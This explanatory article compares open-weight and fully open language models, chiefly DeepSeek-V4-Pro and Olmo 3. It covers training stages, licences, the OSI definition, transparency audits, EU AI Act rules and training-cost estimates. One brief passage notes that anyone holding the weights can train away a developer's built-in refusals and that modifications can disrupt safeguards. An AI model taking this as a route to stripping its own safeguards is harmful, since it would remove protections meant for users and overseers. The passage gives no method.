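# Open-weight language models and the limits of open source: what outsiders can reproduce, verify and safely modify

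## How a language model is made and what a weight release contains

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot builds its answers by repeating this calculation and adding one piece at a time. The model's weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if its developer withholds everything else. Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data and training code, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source", a term with several competing definitions in AI.

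DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a typical weight release, though the model is unusually large. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights with a technical report in April 2026. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published Olmo 3, a family of smaller models, together with the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. A model released with all of this is called fully open.

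### Weights and tokens

Both models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights and passes on the result. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. Nobody sets it by hand, and it means almost nothing on its own. The architecture, the plan of the layers and connections, determines how the weights combine. Together, the architecture and the weights determine what the model outputs.

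DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, also called parameters, in 61 layers. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer has 384 "experts", or separate blocks of weights, and a routing step picks six of them for each piece of text, alongside one expert that always runs. The model therefore uses only about 49 billion weights, or 3 per cent, at a time. This reduces computation but not storage, since the next piece of text may need any of the other experts.

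The pieces of text are called tokens, and are usually words or parts of words. A tokenizer, a small component that comes with the weights, splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At every step, the model outputs a probability for each of them, and the software running it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

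### The stages of training

**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. The training program then feeds the text to the model and compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter and 0.69 for one half. The program works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each move, and the batch size, the number of tokens the program averages over before each move. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million,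 which implies at least about 350,000 moves.

The inputs are text, code, settings and many processors. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Olmo 3 models needed far fewer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger of the two, with 32 billion weights, trained for 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and a further 35 days on 1,024, over 5.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

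**Mid-training** continues the same procedure with different text. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining amount, and mixed its best earlier data with mathematics problems, code, questions and answers, instructions and examples of written-out reasoning. It ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, rich in long scientific documents, to extend the length of text it can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens. DeepSeek also extended the length in steps, from 4,000 tokens to a million, but about the content of its mid-training it says only that it added "agentic data", which comes from tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, to improve coding. The result of mid-training is still called a base model, even though the Olmo team had already included instructions and reasoning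 to prepare it for later stages.

**Supervised fine-tuning** is the first step of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The model learns to answer prompts by training mainly on examples paired with good answers, written by people or other models. This takes much less computation than pretraining but more trial and error. The Olmo team, for example, tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate copy of its base model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. DeepSeek (2026) says in its technical documentation that its own research team makes the question-and-answer pairs by hand or automatically, "with a small portion potentially based on user input".

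**Preference training** deals with qualities that have no single correct answer, such as tone or helpfulness. A person or a model compares two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to imitate these judgements and then scores each answer. The Olmo team trained directly on pairs of compared answers. DeepSeek replaced the usual scoring model with the model being trained, which graded answers against written criteria. It reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

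**Reinforcement learning** uses problems without example answers to imitate. The model generates attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker can compare a mathematical result with a known solution or run tests on code. Developers must therefore supply the problems, the checkers and often a simulated computer for the model to work in. Longer training at this stage can improve the model. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

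DeepSeek's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced more than ten specialist models. In a further step, the company merged these into one by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. The final model generated text, and training moved its probabilities for each token closer to those of the specialists. Nobody outside the company has seen most of the specialist models behind the weights that people download.

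### Two releases side by side

DeepSeek's download folder on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, contains a folder of code for running the model, another for converting conversations into the model's input format, a few small configuration files, and many weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each. The MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, covers both the weights and the code. DeepSeek's April model card, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, also lists the base model as a separate download, so outsiders can compare the model before and after post-training. The Olmo 3 release includes all these parts and most of what was used to produce them.

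| Artefact | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Olmo 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion active per token | 32 billion weights, all active |
| Base-model weights | Yes | Yes |
| Finished weights | Yes | Yes, in reasoning and direct-answer versions |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None listed | Yes, for the training stages |
| Pretraining data | No; a general description of more than 32 trillion tokens | Yes: a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it |
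| Mid-training data | No | Yes: 100 billion tokens, plus the source pool |
| Fine-tuning data | No | Yes |
| Preference data | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning problems | No | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Not in the download folder | Yes |
| Data-processing code | Not in the download folder | Yes, including deduplication and mixing recipes |
| Training settings | Many, in the technical report | Yes, in the report and the code |
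| Training logs | No | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Internal framework | Yes, with a tool for finding test questions in training data |

The DeepSeek column reflects selective disclosure. DeepSeek describes the architecture in detail and gives the learning rates, the batch size and even a stabilising constant of 10⁻²⁰ in one of its optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. It covers the corpus in two paragraphs, explaining that it built on the data of its previous model generation, filtered out mass-produced web pages, enlarged the multilingual part and favoured long documents such as scientific papers. It does not list the sources or give proportions, so an outsider cannot tell what share of the text was code.

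The gap can also widen after the first release. In August 2026 DeepSeek replaced the April version, which it had called a preview, with an official one. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the new version keeps the old structure, adds a module for faster generation, and scores 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, up from 12.8. Most of that gain presumably comes from further training. The card includes benchmark scores and instructions for running the model but doesn't describe that training.

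Comparing the two columns requires some caution, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has fifty times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 and was trained on six times as many tokens. Someone who wants full documentation currently has to accept a much smaller model.

### What the weights alone permit

Anyone with the right hardware can run a downloaded model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running that model with the vLLM software, lists the April version at about 865 gigabytes on disk, and most of the set-ups it recommends use eight data-centre GPUs. People without such a machine can rent one or use a company that hosts the same weights.

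Running a known copy matters for research because a downloaded file does not change. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that closed products change while people are using them. On one test of recognising prime numbers, performance differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the experiment. A downloaded model also comes without the hidden instructions, filters and search tools that surround a commercial chatbot, so a researcher can attribute its output to the model itself.

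Weights also give researchers access to the model's full set of output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. Leaves would be an odd but possible filling, while water would be impossible. With the weights, a researcher can look up the probability of each word and check whether the model ranks leaves above water. A chatbot's reply shows only the word it selected, which may be neither, and any probabilities it writes when asked may not match the ones it calculates.

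Researchers with the weights can also record a model's internal states, the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a text. They can look for patterns that correspond to a concept, or alter the states and observe the effect. Michaelov and colleagues judge weights sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but only sometimes for explaining a model's internal mechanisms. Studying how training data shaped a behaviour may also require the data itself or checkpoints saved during training.

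Anyone with the weights can continue training the model. Fine-tuning on a modest dataset can adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Users can also train away the refusals that the developer built in. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make anyone install a corrected version.

An outsider who has the files can also try to reproduce, verify or modify the model. Reproducing it means repeating its training, and most of what that requires is missing for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Verifying it means testing the developer's account against the weights, for instance by checking whether the stated recipe produced them or whether they contain undisclosed behaviour. A weight release is best suited to modifying the model, although changing one behaviour can disrupt others, including the safeguards.

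## Judging how open a release is

An outsider can judge how open a release is by checking what the licence permits, listing what is missing from the download and would have to be replaced, and scoring the documentation against a fixed checklist. A release can do well on one of these and badly on another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has a permissive licence but undisclosed training data. A long technical report can obscure a gap like this, so it helps to choose the checklist before reading the report.

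### Reading the licence

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, approves licences that let anyone use, change and share a program for any purpose. Two of them, MIT and Apache 2.0, are common among language models. Both require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. DeepSeek's choice of MIT therefore settles, for most users, whether they may legally use, change and share the model.

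Many other models have less clear licences. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a 2025 study of model licences, found MIT or Apache 2.0 on 28 per cent of the models in its sample and an "unknown license" on more than half. People who download a model without a licence cannot be sure they may use it at all. Custom licences that restrict use were also becoming more common, especially for flagship models. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The base model's licence is also worth checking, because most models in the sample were built on larger ones, and a fine-tuned Llama is still subject to Meta's terms.

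A licence's familiar name can mislead readers about its terms. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, expected the Chinese company Moonshot to release its Kimi K3 model under a "Modified MIT" licence, which adds conditions to the standard MIT text and does not have Open Source Initiative approval.

An approved licence covers only the files the developer has released. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used open models have an approved licence, but the licence alone does not make them open-source AI. A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, complained that the French company Mistral could put an Apache licence on its weights and "benefit from open-washing" while withholding the data and code used to make them.

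### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

OSI published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. Under the definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. They must also have the "preferred form" for modifying it, a phrase from older software licences that means the version a programmer would choose to work on. For a machine-learning system, this has three components:

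- **Parameters**, meaning the weights and other configuration settings.
- **Code**, meaning everything the developer used to process the data and to train and run the system, including the settings.
- **Data information**, meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must include a complete description of all the training data, including its source and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all the training data that is publicly available or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it. The definition does not require the developer to supply the data itself, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) notes.

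An outsider can check the downloaded files against this list. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not meet the requirements for code or data information. OSI presents the Olmo models as examples of open-source AI.

The lack of a requirement to publish data caused a long dispute. Those who defend leaving it out mainly cite copyright law. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, another forum discussion, pointed out that the EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The EU's exceptions let a developer copy a web page to train a model but not republish it. If open-source AI had to come with its full dataset, open developers could not rely on these exceptions, while closed developers still could. Using only public domain works would not solve this, because copyright expires at different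 times in different countries. For instance, the first version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but remains protected in Germany under an 1892 treaty.

Privacy is the other obstacle. The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* gives the example of a model that recognises bone cancer. The developer cannot publish patients' scans but can publish the code, an exact account of the training and an anonymised sample. A hospital elsewhere could then train a slightly different version on its own X-rays. The same post describes the principle as requiring "all the data that can be made available legally". This goes further than the definition's text, which asks for descriptions and lists of the data.

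Critics think a description of the training data is not enough. Jasser and several co-authors call a model open source only if its architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public. Jasser gives the example of a model that leaves an important event out of a history lesson. The teacher needs to know whether the original data lacked the event, the developer removed it while preparing the data, or later training suppressed it. Inspecting the weights would not settle this, and a general description of the corpus probably wouldn't either, since it would rarely mention a single event.

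The copyright argument is strong. The Allen Institute published trillions of tokens for Olmo 3, but that does not show that every country's law permits doing so. Even so, data information is a poor substitute for the data when someone wants to check a particular fact about a model, such as whether its training text contained a given test question. It works better for building a similar model, but only if the sources remain available. The defender's example assumes web text with a record of past versions, whereas most pages change or disappear. The definition also does not specify how close a "substantially equivalent" system must be.

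### Comparing weights with compiled software

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a model's source. Programmers write software as source code, and a compiler translates it into a file that a computer can run but people find very hard to read or change. Some critics see weights as a compiled file, training as the compiler, and the data and training code as the source. On this view, "source" means whatever someone needs to rebuild the program or model, so releasing only the weights is like giving away a program without its source code. For example, a company that wants a model with no knowledge of its competitors would do best to delete every mention of them from the data and train again, which it cannot do with only the weights.

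One counterargument is that very few people want to rebuild a model. Most want to change its behaviour a little, and the weights are the most convenient starting point for that. A software developer in the OSI discussion said that retraining even Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion weights, was far beyond their budget, and that the weights were "the form I need and want".

Model weights are easier to modify than compiled software, which takes slow, specialised work to change without its source. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model. Developers also work from existing weights, as the Olmo team did when it extended its training run to produce Olmo 3.1.

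Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, has argued about "preferred form" for more than twenty years. According to the same OSI discussion, one question its members ask is whether the original author has an advantage from materials that nobody else has. For fine-tuning, DeepSeek and an outsider are in similar positions because both can start from the same base model, although DeepSeek also has its own fine-tuning data. An outsider who wants to remove a source from the corpus and train again has almost none of the necessary materials, while DeepSeek has all of them. Weights are therefore an adequate source for adapting a model but not for rebuilding it.

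Open weights alone are inadequate for some kinds of study. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. The experiment required both the full dataset and the checkpoints.

### An audit of 41 releases

Outsiders can score a release's documentation against the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford that lists yes-or-no indicators of what developers disclose. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies 24 of the indicators, all concerning pretraining, to 41 releases from 17 model families. Fifteen cover where the data came from, how the developer processed it and what it contains. The other nine cover computing power, training methods, any earlier models behind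 the release, and overlap between training data and tests.

A release scored a point only if its official documents fully met a requirement. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, gathered the evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers then checked every score. The second researcher could see the first's decisions, so the study has no independent measure of how often two people would agree.

The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The 14 releases that Islam and Zaman classed as open-source or reproducible averaged 16.07, and none scored below 14.

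Part of this gap follows from how they formed the groups. They classed a release as reproducible if outsiders had substantial access to its training code and to either its data or information for reproducing that data. Of the 24 indicators, one awards a point for training code and another for data that outsiders could reassemble. All 14 reproducible releases met both indicators and no open-weight release met either, which accounts for two points of the gap of nearly eleven.

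Four indicators about licensed data and data from the developer's own users account for a further 3.7 points. A developer can earn these points by stating that it used no such data, which is easy for a team that trains only on public datasets. These six indicators make up just over half the gap. The rest still reflects a large difference in documentation, including how developers filtered their text.

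Comparisons within families are more informative because they show how openness changes from one release to the next. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Meta named seven data sources for the first Llama and gave their shares, such as 67 per cent from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Llama 3.1 it gave shares only for broad categories: 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text.

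DeepSeek's first three releases in the audit scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. V3 lost the points for explaining how and why DeepSeek processed its data, but gained one for naming its hardware. V3.2 lost the hardware point. V4-Flash, the last release and the smaller counterpart to V4-Pro, lost the point for explaining whether it derived from an earlier model. Islam and Zaman carried information forward only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a release could lose a point even if DeepSeek had not withdrawn the older document.

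The total score can also stay the same while the individual points change. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points and lost three others. For instance, it gained the point for describing web crawling and lost the point Olmo 2 had earned for reporting the computation used in the final run.

None of the 41 releases met the requirement on train–test overlap, under which developers must report, for every test they publish, how much of it appeared in the training data. Without this, readers cannot tell how far a high score reflects memorised answers. Some developers reported overlap for selected tests but still scored zero. Llama 3.1 also scored zero for computation because Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations without explaining how it had measured or estimated it. Since a zero can mean anything from no disclosure to a nearly complete answer, anyone using the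 checklist should record the reason beside each score.

### Scoring DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Eight of the indicators are enough to show how the scoring works. The Olmo 3 scores below come from Islam and Zaman, and the V4-Pro scores match the ones they gave V4-Flash.

| Indicator | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Olmo 3 | Reason for DeepSeek's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 1 | 1 | 33 trillion tokens |
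| How the developer acquired the data | 0 | 1 | General categories, without a complete list of methods |
| Share of each subject or type of site | 0 | 1 | No proportions |
| Share of each language | 0 | 0 | A larger multilingual part, but no figures |
| Enough detail to assemble the data again | 0 | 1 | No list of sources |
| Code for training and running the model | 0 | 1 | Code for running it only |
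| Stages of pretraining | 1 | 1 | Described in the technical report |
| Overlap with every reported test | 0 | 0 | No complete account |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | |

Most of these decisions are easy, but data acquisition is harder to score. Under the checklist, the developer should state which of several methods it used, including web crawling, existing datasets, licensing, its own users and text generated by models. DeepSeek states in its V4 documentation that pretraining "primarily uses" two categories of data, one of them public information from the internet. "Primarily" allows for other categories, and "public information" could mean the company's own crawl or someone else's dataset. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the 2025 edition of the index, provides a precedent for a zero. It gave the company no point for an answer that mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed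 data and ruled out synthetic data for the V3 base model.

Outsiders should weight the rows according to their purpose. Knowing the size of the corpus helps someone estimate the cost of repeating the training, but it doesn't help someone who wants to search the corpus for test questions. V4-Pro effectively scores zero for that second purpose.

### Other indexes

Islam and Zaman left out everything after pretraining. The European Open Source AI Index covers more of the process, with separate assessments of the data and weights for the base model and the finished model, as well as training code, several kinds of documentation and licences. In August 2026 it listed more than 120 models, apparently from most to least open. Olmo came fourth, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 were slightly below the middle. DeepSeek's V4 was still missing four months after its release, so outsiders may have to score a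 new model themselves.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, applied a simpler test to sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the data recipe that OSI's definition requires. The result covers only prominent models, but the report's introduction mentions a Swiss public model released with its weights, data and training code.

### The rules in the European Union

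The EU's AI Act uses a looser definition of open source than OSI does. It normally requires developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes most large language models, to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. It exempts developers from both duties if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The same conditions exempt developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. A developer can qualify for these exemptions without publishing the training data or training code.

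The licence still matters. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not count a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or limits the number of users, as Llama's does. *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the guidelines are non-binding.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which puts V4-Pro's pretraining at about 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The Act counts cumulative training, so DeepSeek's later training stages could push the total over the threshold.

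Every developer, open or not, must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must identify large public datasets and describe any private, synthetic or user data. For text from the web, it must name the crawlers, state the collection period and list the top 10 per cent of scraped domains. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers must publish the summary by the time they place the model on the EU market, but they have until August 2027 for models placed there before 2 August 2025. Anyone who modifies a model enough to count as the provider of a new one needs to summarise only the data used for the modification.

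These summaries could give outsiders a first list of websites to investigate, but they do not have to include exact data proportions or a filtering recipe. They fall well short of the data information OSI requires, and short of what outsiders would need to repeat the training.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler reported in December, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the office had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

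Compliance has been poor so far. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that tracks the summaries, had found 39 by early August. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also cited Common Crawl without stating which version they used, and because the archive changes over time, readers could not look up the pages.

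By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked a required one, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. AIAL grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. The fully open Swiss model Apertus received an A and an A+. DeepSeek had by then published a summary for V4, but it received a D+ on both counts and ranked third from last among the 64 graded. OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

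## Estimating what it would cost to repeat the training

An outsider can estimate the cost of a training run from the number of weights the model uses for each token and the number of tokens it was trained on, which developers often publish. By this method, repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining on rented processors would cost roughly $12 million to $55 million. This covers one successful run by someone who already has the data, the code and the right settings, which usually cost more to obtain than the run itself.

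### From weights and tokens to dollars

The first step is to count the arithmetic operations, using the same rule of thumb as for the EU's threshold:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

As the model processes a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If all 1.6 trillion weights were active, the same run would need 33 times as much computation.

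The second step converts operations into GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the most operations a GPU can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves on useful work, and is well below 100 per cent because processors wait for data and for one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that developers use Nvidia's H800 chip. It has the same peak speed as the better-known H100, 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. Denain and Wu expect pretraining to achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that peak speed.

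The last step is to multiply by the rental price, which they put at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For V4-Pro the results are:

| Precision | Utilisation | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | $1.50 | 7.8 million | $12 million |
| 16-bit | 25% | $2.00 | 10.9 million | $22 million |
| 16-bit | 15% | $3.00 | 18.2 million | $55 million |
| 8-bit | 35% | $1.50 | 5.1 million | $8 million |
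| 8-bit | 25% | $2.00 | 7.1 million | $14 million |
| 8-bit | 15% | $3.00 | 11.9 million | $36 million |

Denain and Wu treat the ends of both ranges as 10th and 90th percentiles. The cheapest and most expensive rows each combine two of these extremes, so a cost nearer the middle is more likely.

The 8-bit rows are lower because a GPU can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second for 8-bit training, which cuts the cost by about a third at the same utilisation. The real saving may be smaller, since a faster processor can spend more of its time idle. DeepSeek probably trained V4-Pro largely in 8-bit precision, since *DeepSeek-V4* refers to the company's "existing FP8 training framework" (FP8 is an 8-bit number format).

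DeepSeek's account of its infrastructure and training doesn't give GPU-hours, the number of chips or a price, so outsiders can't check these figures directly. It is also an assumption that DeepSeek trained on H800s, since it tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei processors.

Repeating the training takes a large cluster as well as money. On the 1,024 GPUs used to train Olmo 3, the 16-bit version of V4-Pro's pretraining would take between ten months and two years. On 10,000 GPUs it would take one to two and a half months, if utilisation did not fall at that size.

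### Testing the method on known runs

Olmo 3 is a good test of the formula because its developers published the inputs and enough detail to calculate the GPU-hours actually used. The larger model has 32 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. Ettinger and colleagues report 41 per cent utilisation on H100s. The formula gives about 720,000 GPU-hours, but the dates and cluster sizes they list work out to 977,000.

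Part of the gap arises because the factor of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The team measured 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, which implies about 780,000 GPU-hours. Most of the remaining 200,000 presumably went on crashes, restarts and periods when the cluster ran below full speed. Utilisation averaged about 30 per cent over the whole run, within Denain and Wu's range.

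Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the process from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the first reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The later 21-day extension that produced Olmo 3.1 Think would add about $226,000 at the same rate.

The result is similar for a smaller model from the Italian company Engineering Group. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 16 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. The team trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens with A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and measured an average utilisation of 21 per cent in pretraining. With that figure, the formula gives about 190,000 GPU-hours, while the training used roughly 235,000. Using Olmo 3's 41 per cent instead would have given an estimate of fewer than 100,000.

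*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) made a similar check on OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022. It estimated that the final run cost $1.5 million, while Meta's training log implied $1.98 million, possibly because Meta paid more per hour than the estimate assumed. The estimates were too low in all three cases, by 19 to 26 per cent. An outsider should probably add about a quarter to any figure based on a developer's stated utilisation.

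The best-known published training cost is DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million for V3, released in December 2024. The company multiplied 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. It stated that this left out earlier research and experiments, but many news reports in early 2025 treated the figure as the cost of developing the model. Ettinger and colleagues mention it as an example of the usual practice of giving a single dollar figure. For Olmo 3, they also reported elapsed time because they thought it more representative.

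The V3 figure is still useful for estimating the cost of training V4-Pro. V3 had 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek therefore achieved the equivalent of 33 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, close to the top of Denain and Wu's range. If it trained V4-Pro equally efficiently, pretraining took about 8.2 million GPU-hours, or $16.5 million at $2 an hour. An outsider without DeepSeek's training software would probably pay more.

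### Costs outside the formula

Attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer, because the model compares each token with more earlier ones. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens. The model's design reduces the extra work by compressing earlier text and, in some layers, using only selected parts of it, but DeepSeek first trained the model for a long stage with ordinary attention. The formula assigns the same amount of compute to every token, regardless of the text's length.

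It also assumes that every step counts towards the final model. In practice the loss sometimes jumps, and the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek reports such instability and describes a remedy that slows training by about 20 per cent while it is switched on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, records 40 rollbacks during the pretraining of the largest model. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, which is more than Olmo 3's main mid-training stage but only about 1 per cent of the K2 model's own pretraining. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before engineers went back further.

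The formula is least reliable for reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing used for each stage of Olmo 3. The larger reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning. Even at 15 per cent utilisation, the formula gives fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours for this stage, which took 95,900.

Most of the difference comes from generating the attempts that the checker scores, which took 68,500 of the GPU-hours. The model produces each attempt one token at a time, and the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. A separate group of GPUs updated the weights and was idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts.

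V4-Pro's post-training was more elaborate, with more than ten specialist models to train and merge. DeepSeek also built a system for the models to practise on, which can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once in a single cluster. Its description of these stages includes no token counts, so outsiders can't calculate even a rough cost for them. The estimate of $12 million to $55 million therefore covers only the base model.

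### Development costs more than the final run

Before a final run, developers train many smaller or shorter models to compare data mixtures, learning rates and designs. Some of these runs fail. Morrison and colleagues added up the computing time for development and final runs across the whole Olmo 3 family, which includes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The total was 8.34 million GPU-hours, and development used 82.2 per cent of it. At $2 per GPU-hour, the project cost about $16.7 million, including about $3 million for the final runs.

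| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Share spent on development | Total cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | $0.6 million |
| Preference training | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% | $0.1 million |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% | $1.0 million |
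| Reinforcement learning: writing attempts | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% | $1.8 million |
| **All stages** | **8,335,000** | **1,485,000** | **82.2%** | **$16.7 million** |

Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are large, yet the team still spent two hours on experiments for every hour of final training. In mid-training the ratio was 39 to 1, because the final runs were short and the team tried many combinations of data before choosing one.

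The table leaves out the 4.9 million GPU-hours that the Allen Institute spent generating and filtering synthetic training data on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips. Adding these hours to the table's total would be misleading, because Morrison and colleagues counted each chip's two processing units separately, and neither unit is comparable to an H100.

Development also seems to take a larger share than it used to. In an earlier analysis of models trained mainly through pretraining, Morrison and other colleagues put the share at about half. For BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model released by an international research consortium in 2022, the final run used 37 per cent of the project's energy, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, because each has its own data and settings to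 choose.

Answering even a narrow question can be expensive. *LinMix* (2026) studied how to choose the proportions of different kinds of training text. Its experiments involved more than 7,000 models of up to about 100 million weights and a few dozen with 1 billion or 4 billion. The published experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours. Preliminary work and failed jobs raised the total to an estimated 51,000, which would cost about $100,000 at $2 an hour.

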